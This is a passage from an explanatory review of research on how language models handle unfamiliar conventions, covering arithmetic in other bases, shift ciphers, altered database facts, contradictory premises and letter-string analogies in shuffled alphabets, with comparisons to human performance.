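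A model might conceivably memorise all 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. An accuracy of 83.4 percent on a random sample of those must come largely from some kind of calculation rather than from recalling whole sums.

A single method would also produce different rates of decline if it were more reliable in one base than another. Suppose a model gets each column right with a fixed probability. At 99 percent per column, accuracy on sums of two, three and four digits would be 98, 97 and 96 percent. At 62 percent per column, it would be 38, 24 and 15 percent, which is close to GPT-4's results in base 9 except for the three-digit sums. The other bases, including base 10, fit less well because accuracy falls faster than this calculation predicts.

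Recall may still matter for single-digit sums. Schoolchildren memorize the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and combine them with a method for carrying. Someone who adds this way would make mistakes in base 9 because they know only the base-10 sums, even though their carrying method is general. GPT-4's results are compatible with this kind of partial recall.

Worked examples are a better test because they cannot supply the answers to 1,000 new sums. The team's examples went through each sum column by column.

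| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

One example raised accuracy in base 8 almost to the level of base 10. In base 9, sixteen examples more than doubled accuracy, so GPT-4 must already have had most of a general method. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered accuracy, and Wu and colleagues suspect this has to do with the letters these bases use as extra digits.

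With sixteen examples, a gap of 11 to 13 points remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues say the gains were levelling off and more examples probably wouldn't close the gap. That is plausible for base 9, where going from eight to sixteen examples added only 2.6 points. In base 11 it added 7.3 points and removed about a third of the remaining errors, so GPT-4 might have improved further with more examples.

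Step-by-step prompting had less consistent effects. It helped GPT-4 in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered its accuracy in base 8 from 82.3 to 60.2 percent. One explanation Wu and colleagues offer for such losses is that a model may have memorised answers without knowing how to derive them. This is unlikely for base 8, because accuracy rose to 97.3 percent after one example showed GPT-4 how to set out the working.

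### Whether the variants are equally hard

Wu and colleagues accept that they could not always make a variant exactly as hard as the usual task, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

Wu and colleagues discuss the melody task as an example. The task is to name a note in a melody, such as the second note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", first in C major and then in another key. Someone who remembers the melody as steps in a scale can start in any key, but someone who remembers it in C has to recall the note and then take the extra step of transposing it. Wu and colleagues reply that needing this step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

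The published figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra step could lower accuracy. GPT-4 recalled 64.3 percent of the notes in C major. The comprehension check asks for a given note of the new scale, which is roughly the extra step, and GPT-4 got 94.3 percent of those right. If it did the two steps in sequence, its accuracy should have been about 61 percent. It was 44.9 percent, so the extra step explains only about 4 points of the 19-point drop, although the C major figure comes from just 56 questions and could be off by 10 points or more.

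SET has a similar problem that the team does not mention. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, and in a valid set of three cards each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three, so any two cards determine the third. In the variant, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number, so the missing card always has two possible numbers. The player has to check which of the two candidates is on the table. Some of GPT-4's drop from 100 to 61 percent may come from this extra search.

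The variants can also be too easy. In the logic task, a model could replace the odd words with the original ones and solve the familiar problem. Wu and colleagues think this may be why accuracy on the rewritten problems was fairly high.

### Reasoning and reciting together

Scores on most of the variants were still well above chance. In the SET task, two of the twelve cards on the table are given, so a guess at the third would be right about one time in ten. GPT-4 was right 61 percent of the time. On the addition task, guessing would almost never work. So some of what GPT-4 had learned must apply beyond the usual conventions.

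Accuracy on the usual task and its variant also tended to rise and fall together. When GPT-4 had to find one, two or three cards in SET, it scored 100, 24 and 15 percent under the usual rule and 61, 6 and 3 percent under the changed one. Models that were better at a task were generally better at its variant too. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the skill transfers, so they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. The correlation is weaker evidence than the scores themselves, because a problem with more parts would be harder even for a model that used unrelated methods for the task and its variant.

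The room task is an exception. GPT-4 scored 98 percent with the usual directions, the highest of any model, but only 9 percent when the team rotated them by 180 degrees. PaLM 2 scored 84 percent with the usual directions and 91 percent with the rotated ones. Guessing would give about 17 percent, so GPT-4 was making systematic errors, probably by falling back on the usual directions. It made these errors even though it had copied the new directions correctly in the same answer.

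Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, though not necessarily when they have plenty.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of these gaps today is unknown. Researchers have reused parts of the set for other purposes. For example, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which breaks counterfactual reasoning into stages, includes sums in bases 8 and 16 and programs with lists that start at 1. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the value of repeated attempts, giving eight reasoning models sums and multiplications in bases 7 and 10 with numbers of up to ten digits.

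In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in an experiment with number puzzles in different bases. The gap between bases may therefore have shrunk soon after GPT-4, at least on puzzles of that kind. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), however, reports large drops in two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the rules contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model.

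### Altered database tables

More recent work changes facts instead of conventions. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one with real data and one in which they swapped or altered details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates. They asked the same 214 questions about both versions without telling the models which version they were given. The correct answer always followed from the tables in the prompt.

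The questions had three levels. The easiest 61 needed one value from one table. The next 79 required following links between tables, for example from a player to his country and from there to its capital. The other 74 also involved steps such as filtering, counting or putting transfers in order of date. The models had to give a short answer and a brief explanation, with no instruction to reason step by step. These are the results for five of the ten models, with accuracy on the real data first and on the altered data second:

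| | One table | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100.0% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% → 100.0% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7% → 98.4% | 92.4% → 72.2% | 59.5% → 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

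GPT-5.4-Mini lost no points on simple lookups, 10.1 on linked tables and 18.9 on the longest questions. It could evidently read and report an altered value, but often made mistakes when it had to use that value in a longer argument.

Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on what they already know as questions get harder. Their overall results support this less clearly than GPT-5.4-Mini's do, because GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose accuracy fell most on the hardest questions. Most of the others lost more accuracy on linked tables. Wang and Liu point out that a model with low accuracy on the real data has less room to fall. They also left the transfer records unchanged, so some of the longer questions may have depended less on altered facts.

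It is also unclear how many of the errors came from recall. Wang and Liu did not test whether the models could state the real facts without the tables, or count how many wrong answers matched the real data. But they read explanations by hand and found many that relied on real-world knowledge. GPT-4o graded the answers and explanations together. It was given the correct answer and the supporting evidence, but it may also be less reliable when a table contradicts what it learned in training.

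### When a premise contradicts a known fact

The tests in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) require a model to combine a new premise with its own knowledge. The paper introduces them with a counterfactual in the ordinary sense of the word: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

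They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) one statement about cause and effect and asked whether one event causes another. The answer was yes or no, so guessing would give 50 percent. The new statement had one of four relations to what the models already knew:

- It could repeat a known fact, such as that excessive rain causes flooding. Both models scored between 90 and 100 percent.
- It could add something new, such as that excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, followed by the question whether rain improves Timmy's health. Accuracy was between 60 and 75 percent.
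- It could contradict a known fact, such as by claiming that excessive rain makes deserts expand, followed by the question whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. Accuracy fell to around 50 percent.
- It could be irrelevant to the question. Both models did well, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

The questions may be partly responsible for the reasoning model's surprisingly low scores on contradictory premises. Someone told that rain makes deserts expand could reasonably say that rain still doesn't help cacti, because the premise doesn't cancel rain's other effects and a larger desert need not make a cactus grow. The prompt for immediate answers also invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which makes it less clear how much outside knowledge to use. The team generated the chains of events by prompting a language model and reports no human answers for comparison, so some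 of the expected answers may be debatable.

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations raised its accuracy on new information to about 90 percent but barely helped with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to make models factual also make them less likely to accept false premises. To remove this influence, they trained small networks from scratch on invented facts. Further training on counterfactual questions taught these networks to repeat the name in the premise, even when the premise was irrelevant. When the same kind of question was instead mixed into the original training data, the networks learned when to override a stored fact, and accuracy approached 100 percent even on the hardest of the three types of question.

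## Decoding ciphers when the answer is likely or unlikely text

Simple ciphers let researchers separate the effect of a rare convention from that of an improbable answer, which Wu and colleagues' tasks could not do, because the cipher and the hidden message can be varied independently. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way and found that the commonness of the cipher and the probability of the message both make a large difference to performance.

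A shift cipher moves every letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. To decode it, you move each letter back. With a shift of 13, usually called rot-13, "pbyq" becomes "cold":

- p is letter 16, and 16 − 13 = 3, which is c.
- b is letter 2, and 2 − 13 = −11. Adding 26 gives 15, which is o.
- y is letter 25, and 25 − 13 = 12, which is l.
- q is letter 17, and 17 − 13 = 4, which is d.

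The method is the same for every shift and every message, so a system that applies it reliably should do about equally well on all of them.

### Common and rare shifts

People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Explanations of ciphers often use shifts of 1 or 3, the latter because Julius Caesar used it. These three shifts were the most common in a large collection of web text, where rot-13 was over 100 times as common as a shift of 12.

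McCoy and colleagues had the models decode the same 100 news sentences, encoded with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave one solved example, and the models answered without writing out any steps. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with rot-13. It scored below 3 percent with every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21 percent with rot-13 and zero with all the others.

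The number of places to count can't explain this, because GPT-4 scored only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Nor can the probability of the answers, because the sentences were the same throughout. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, even though rot-13 was by far the most common in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

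The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on all the ciphers. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have had a more general method than GPT-4, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

### Likely and unlikely messages

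For the second manipulation, the cipher was always rot-13 and the sentences varied. The most probable ones came from a news site. To make less probable versions, McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with others that were grammatical but unexpected, and to make the least probable ones, they shuffled the words of these new sentences:

- Likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
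- Unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the unlikely ones. The encoded versions were about equally improbable in all three groups, so the difference came from how likely the answers were. Accuracy was also higher for likely answers in other tasks with a fixed procedure. When GPT-4 put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97 percent when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was an unlikely one.

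McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models preferred ordinary sentences to odd ones, since low accuracy on odd sentences doesn't show this. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "own" to "owl". When decoding the altered sentences, both models wrote the original sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "otters" back to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". The researchers did not test people, but they expect that people would make this kind of correction too.

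Input probability mattered less. When encoding sentences in rot-13, GPT-4 scored 21 percent on likely sentences and 11 percent on unlikely ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's performance on three other tasks (reversing words, forming acronyms and translating into Pig Latin).

In the encoding task, the correct output is gibberish whether or not the original sentence is likely, so a preference for likely outputs should affect likely and unlikely sentences about equally. The remaining gap between them suggests that the encoding procedure itself depended somewhat on content. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorised the rot-13 versions of particular words.

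Encoding was also much harder than decoding overall. In rot-13, the two are the same operation, since moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter. Yet GPT-4 scored 51 percent when decoding gibberish into likely sentences and 21 percent when encoding likely sentences into gibberish.

### Evidence and expectation

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference for likely answers with Bayes' rule. A system trained to predict text has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

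> P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a possible output fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable that output is before taking the input into account. Only one message fits a given cipher text and shift, so every other message should have a likelihood of zero and the prior shouldn't matter. But a model's estimates are rarely that precise. If it assigns a wrong message even a small likelihood, a high prior can lead it to output that message.

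Suppose a model is decoding the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and the only candidates are "own" ("bja" in rot-13) and "owl" ("bjy"). It usually reads the last letter correctly, so it gives the matching word a likelihood of 0.9 and the other word 0.1. In this sentence, "own" has a prior of 0.99 and "owl" a prior of 0.01.

| Cipher text | Score for "own" | Score for "owl" | Answer |
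|---|---|---|---|
| bja | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | own (correct) |
| bjy | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | own (wrong) |

The letters favour the correct word by nine to one in both rows. In the second row, however, the prior favours the wrong word by 99 to one, so the model gives "own" a probability of 92 percent. If its likelihoods were 0.999 and 0.001 instead, it would give "owl" a probability of 91 percent. Like the threshold in signal detection, the prior determines how much evidence an unlikely answer needs.

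The same account can explain the effect of rare shifts. A model that has seen few examples of a shift has less precise likelihoods, so the prior counts for more. With a shift of 10, GPT-4's wrong answers were often famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Not every error fits this account; for example, with a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a less common word that it had probably picked up from the instructions, which were about ciphers.

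McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models actually calculate a likelihood and a prior, and neither do Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. Cheng and colleagues gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and measured the probability each model assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts, including zero. Random strings contain no evidence about the shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. All the models had clear preferences, which differed between models. This supports the idea that models have default expectations, but it doesn't show how they combine these expectations with evidence.

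### Scoring the steps and the answer separately

This account gives one reason content might affect a model's final answer but not its procedure. For example, a model might work through a sum in base 9 correctly and then write the base-10 result.

Researchers can test whether content affects the procedure or only the answer by having the model write out its steps and scoring them separately from the answer. If the procedure depends on content, the steps should be less accurate when the correct answer is unlikely text. If only the answer is affected, the steps should be equally accurate for likely and unlikely text, but the model should more often give an answer that doesn't match its correct steps when they lead to unlikely text.

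Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, provide the figures for this test. They gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings to decode one letter at a time before writing the whole word. The likely answers were words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the unlikely ones were nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each row below covers 100 strings:

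| | All letters right | Final answer right | Right letters, right answer | Wrong letters, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, likely | 26% | 53% | 19 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
| Shift of 4, unlikely | 21% | 8% | 7 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| Shift of 13, likely | 16% | 70% | 15 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| Shift of 13, unlikely | 16% | 26% | 7 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

GPT-4 decoded the individual letters about equally well whether the answer was likely or not, but its final answers were 44 or 45 points less accurate when the answer was unlikely. When all its letters were right, it gave the right final answer for 34 of 42 likely words but only 14 of 37 unlikely ones. It also recovered from wrong letters far more often when the answer was a real word. For example, it might still answer "stay" after decoding the letters as "staz".

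So in these cases, most of the effect arose between the written steps and the answer. Some of the errors may have been spelling mistakes, since language models write text in chunks of several letters and may assemble unfamiliar strings less reliably. The table doesn't show whether the wrong answers were more probable than the right ones, as they were in the "owl" experiment.

Prabhakar and colleagues report that across all shifts, the final answers were generally less accurate than the letters. In this table, that is true only for unlikely answers with a shift of 4, so the balance between helpful and harmful corrections probably varies with the shift.

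### Probability, memorisation and errors in the steps

The same study identifies three influences on GPT-4's performance: the probability of the answer, memorisation of common shifts, and errors that accumulate with the number of steps. In a regression on whether each answer was correct, all three were statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This makes sense if GPT-4 sometimes counted forward, because moving one place forward has the same result as moving 25 places back. The number of steps for each letter is then

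> min(shift, 26 − shift)

GPT-4 also confused the two directions. When the shift was between 20 and 23, many of its wrong letters were those it would get by counting the shorter distance around the alphabet in the wrong direction.

Accuracy was highest for rot-13, although by this measure it should be the hardest cipher. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could reach a rot-13 answer either through the letters it had written or directly from memory. This would explain why it recovered from wrong letters more often with rot-13 than with a shift of 4.

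Memorisation probably helped with the letters too. GPT-4 got all seven letters right about 24 percent of the time with a shift of 4, which takes 28 steps in total. If every step had the same chance of error and nothing else mattered, it would have done so only about 1 percent of the time with rot-13, which takes 91 steps, but it did so 16 percent of the time. A common convention such as rot-13 therefore seems to make the procedure itself more reliable, whereas a likely answer mostly helps at the end.

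Two further experiments bear on whether writing out the steps helped GPT-4 decode the text. When it had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached without any steps, which was zero for most shifts. But when the worked example in the prompt contained wrong letters, its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4 evidently needed to write the letters down but didn't need to learn from the example how to find them.

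The team also gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers. For example, "fgnl", the rot-13 form of "stay", becomes 5, 6, 13, 11, and the answer is 18, 19, 0, 24. GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could clearly do the arithmetic, but it averaged 32 percent when it decoded letters one at a time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of likely words. The number version had no familiar word to compete with the correct answer, but it also gave GPT-4 an explicit formula and didn't require it to convert letters to positions.

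### OpenAI's o1

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems might remove these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained this way.

Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92 percent for the most probable sentences and 47 percent for the least probable. It also did better with likely answers when it reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin and moved misplaced articles such as "the", although it outperformed the earlier models on many of these problems.

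The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared with o1-preview. It scored about the same on both tasks in each of five pairs of common and rare tasks, including rot-13 and a shift of 12. When forming acronyms, it got 100 percent right using the first letters of words and 99.9 percent using the second letters, compared with 76 and 3 percent for GPT-4.

Some of these scores were too close to perfect to show a difference, so the team made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the words into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It also did better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were less likely, but not when they were ordinary. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model needs more precise evidence to reach an unlikely answer.

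OpenAI did not release o1-preview's chain of thought but did report its length in tokens. The model tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers in all four tasks. It also used far more for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even though its accuracy was almost the same as on the common versions. The lengths were nearly identical for the other three pairs of common and rare versions.

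Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that the steps were harder. Most encoded messages contain ordinary sentences, so a careful solver who got a jumble of words would suspect a mistake and check the work again. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1-preview might also favour chains of thought that lead to more plausible answers. Testing this would require comparing its steps with its final answers, which is impossible while the steps are hidden.

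### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with likely and unlikely sentences on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest later test is Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, who compared ordinary English with nonsense words. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was the only one that had much success. When it was free to write out its working, it decoded this share of the messages:

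| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. This is plausible for a shift of 3, but the gap is still 40 points with a shift of 6 and 36 points with a shift of 9, where there would have been far fewer examples to memorise. A preference for likely text would explain the gap at all three shifts.

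In another condition, GPT-4o had to write a table showing what each letter becomes and then give its answer. Its tables were correct for both English and nonsense texts, but with a shift of 3, its combined accuracy on encoding and decoding was 80 percent for English and 6 percent for nonsense. Accuracy on English fell to 10 percent with a shift of 6 and 2 percent with a shift of 9. The size of the shift would have made no difference if GPT-4o had looked up each letter in its table, so it must often have failed to use the table.

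*CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems that includes more complicated ciphers, reports that every model often got names wrong on two of its ciphers. Names are harder to guess from context than most words, so these errors are consistent with models relying on likely text, but names may also be harder to spell.

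## Letter-string analogies in shuffled alphabets, with people tested too

Researchers have given letter-string analogies to people as well as models, so the results can show whether only models lose accuracy under an unfamiliar convention. The eleven tasks with changed rules and the cipher experiments didn't include people. In a typical letter-string problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy with very little background knowledge. They depend on one convention, the order of the alphabet, which researchers can change by shuffling the letters.

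Several teams have given both versions to people and to language models. On simple problems, people do about as well in a new alphabet as in the ordinary one, while the models tested so far do worse. The teams disagree about whether the models are bad at analogies or only at counting.

### GPT-3 and 57 students

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In their problems, the first string changes in one of six ways: a letter is added at the end, the last letter is replaced by a later one in the alphabet, the first letter is replaced by an earlier one, a repeated letter is removed, an out-of-place letter is corrected, or the letters are sorted.

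In the simplest problems, the second string differs from the first only in which letters it uses. Harder problems add one to three "generalisations", such as doubling every letter, so that i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', mostly because it did better on the simplest problems. Accuracy fell for both as the number of generalisations rose, and the same types of problem tended to be hard for both (r = 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve new kinds of analogy without training on them.

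### One problem in two alphabets

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, first posted in 2023, objected that GPT-3 might have seen such puzzles before, since many web pages discuss them. They therefore put the alphabet in a random order:

> xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The same steps solve a problem in either alphabet:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? |
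| What changed | d became e | t became n |
| How the two letters are related | e comes right after d | n comes right after t |
| The same relation for the last letter | m comes right after l | s comes right after c |
| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet at the last step would answer p d i d.

Hodel and West also increased the step from one letter to two. In the shuffled alphabet, q a h v then becomes q a h m, skipping g, and k w b f should become k w b t.

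They tested 121 students, who each solved six ordinary problems, six with the larger step, and six with both changes. The students did about equally well on all three sets. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in four of the six types. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the string. Before the human experiment, Webb had told Hodel and West that he expected people to find the new problems much harder too.

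However, GPT-3 may not have understood the new alphabet. To check this, Hodel and West used problems in the shuffled alphabet with a step of one letter, and counted GPT-3 as passing if it kept at least 30 percent of its usual accuracy. It failed even this test on problems where the first letter moves back.

### Twenty-eight shuffled alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and nine more out of symbols that aren't letters. They recruited 263 people online, who solved 14 problems each, and gave the same kinds of problem to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, accuracy was:

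| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On problems without generalisations, people's accuracy stayed about the same in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPT models' accuracy in this study at about 60 percent in the ordinary alphabet. If that holds for GPT-4, its accuracy must have averaged about 42 percent in the altered alphabets.

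More complex analogies, however, lowered people's scores more than GPT-4's. As the number of generalisations rose from zero to three, people's scores fell by 49 points and GPT-4's by 26. On the hardest problems, both did poorly in every alphabet, including the ordinary one, so those problems are of little use for measuring the effect of shuffling.

The second row of the table understates the gap between people and models because it includes symbol problems, which people did badly on. These made up 28 percent of the human data in that row, about 16 percent of the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none of GPT-3's. Without them, human accuracy could be as high as 50 percent, and GPT-4's could be at most about 33 percent.

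The models mostly passed the comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 scored between 97 and 100 percent. On questions about letters that had moved, GPT-3 fell to 82 percent when asked for the next letter, and GPT-3.5 fell to 75 percent when asked for the previous one.

GPT-3 also compared less well with people on the ordinary alphabet than it had in the original study. Its accuracy was about the same, but these participants did better on the simplest problems than the 57 students had, so "human level" depends partly on which people take the test.

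### GPT-4 with a Python interpreter

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. Webb and colleagues argue that a shuffled alphabet forces a solver to convert letters into positions, which requires precise counting, and that language models count badly. On this view, the models failed at counting, and their ability to reason by analogy was never properly tested.

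They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code. It often used code on these problems without being told to. For the problem that begins with q a h v, it wrote a program to look up each letter's position. It then stated that the last letter had moved forward by two and wrote a second program that applied this rule to k w b f.

The team used the alphabet from Hodel and West, with 99 people solving problems with a step of one and 97 others solving problems with a step of two. The published version of the reply (2025) compares them with GPT-4 under four conditions:

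- When GPT-4 had to give only an answer, it got 21.7 percent right.
- The version with code got 22.5 percent right when the team told it not to run any.
- With a chain of thought, GPT-4 did better than when it answered immediately (p = 0.004), but still much worse than people (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸).
- With code, its accuracy was not significantly different from people's (p = 0.92).

The second condition makes it unlikely that hidden instructions in the code version caused the improvement. GPT-4 might also have seen these problems in training, since Hodel and West had published them before its training data ended. But it did about equally well with code on a new, unpublished alphabet.

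The preprint lists the errors GPT-4 made with code, which gives its number of correct answers out of ten for each type of problem:

| | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter at the end | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |
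| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

"Roughly human" accuracy here means 70 correct answers out of 120, or 58 percent. With so few problems, the true figure could easily be 9 points higher or lower.

Counting can explain the single correct answer in the top right of the table. In the other nine problems, GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the step and assumed it was one. But it also failed all 20 problems with a letter out of place, even though it could look up every position. Of the 50 errors, 23 came from a defensible alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

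### What the code changes

GPT-4 with an interpreter is a different system from GPT-4 alone, and very different from GPT-3 answering immediately, which the original claim was about. Webb and colleagues reply that GPT-4 wrote the code itself and used it only to convert letters into positions. In their printed example, the second program also added two to the position and assembled the answer, but GPT-4 still found the rule. The roles were reversed in many of the SemEval entries on syllogisms, where the model translated the problem and a program did the reasoning.

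The conversion also removes the unfamiliar material. Once GPT-4 has the positions, b f z t → b f z n becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, a pattern in the familiar counting numbers. Webb and colleagues consider this human-like, since people also solve strange problems by turning them into ones they know. Seeing that a shuffled alphabet can be treated like the whole numbers does take some abstraction. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could recognise the form of many of these problems, but much weaker evidence that it could work with that form in unfamiliar material, since its accuracy was only 22 percent when it had to do so.

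Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that solving these problems requires knowing letters' positions in the alphabet. To solve the example in the shuffled alphabet, a person only has to see that n follows t and s follows c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems to involve no arithmetic.

They are right about what the problems require, at least for a step of one, but a model might still approach them in a way that depends on counting. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8 percent of the time, for intervals from −2 to 2. This seems to conflict with its near-perfect score when Lewis and Mitchell asked for the next or previous letter. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, but they also asked different questions.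 Someone can find the letter after t by locating t in the list and reading on, whereas naming an interval means locating two letters and measuring the distance between them. A letter-string problem requires both abilities, because the solver must recognise a relation in the first string before applying it to the second.

### Errors that counting doesn't explain

Stevenson and colleagues tested the counting explanation more directly. They gave five kinds of problem to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. Each model took the test about as many times as there were people in a group. The people and models all worked through the problems in the Latin alphabet first, then in the Greek alphabet, and finally in an ordered list of symbols such as * @ % !.

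| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change, Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | +1 |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | +5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | −22 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | −37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | −46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | −52 |

GPT-4o was far ahead of the children in the Latin alphabet and well behind them with symbols.

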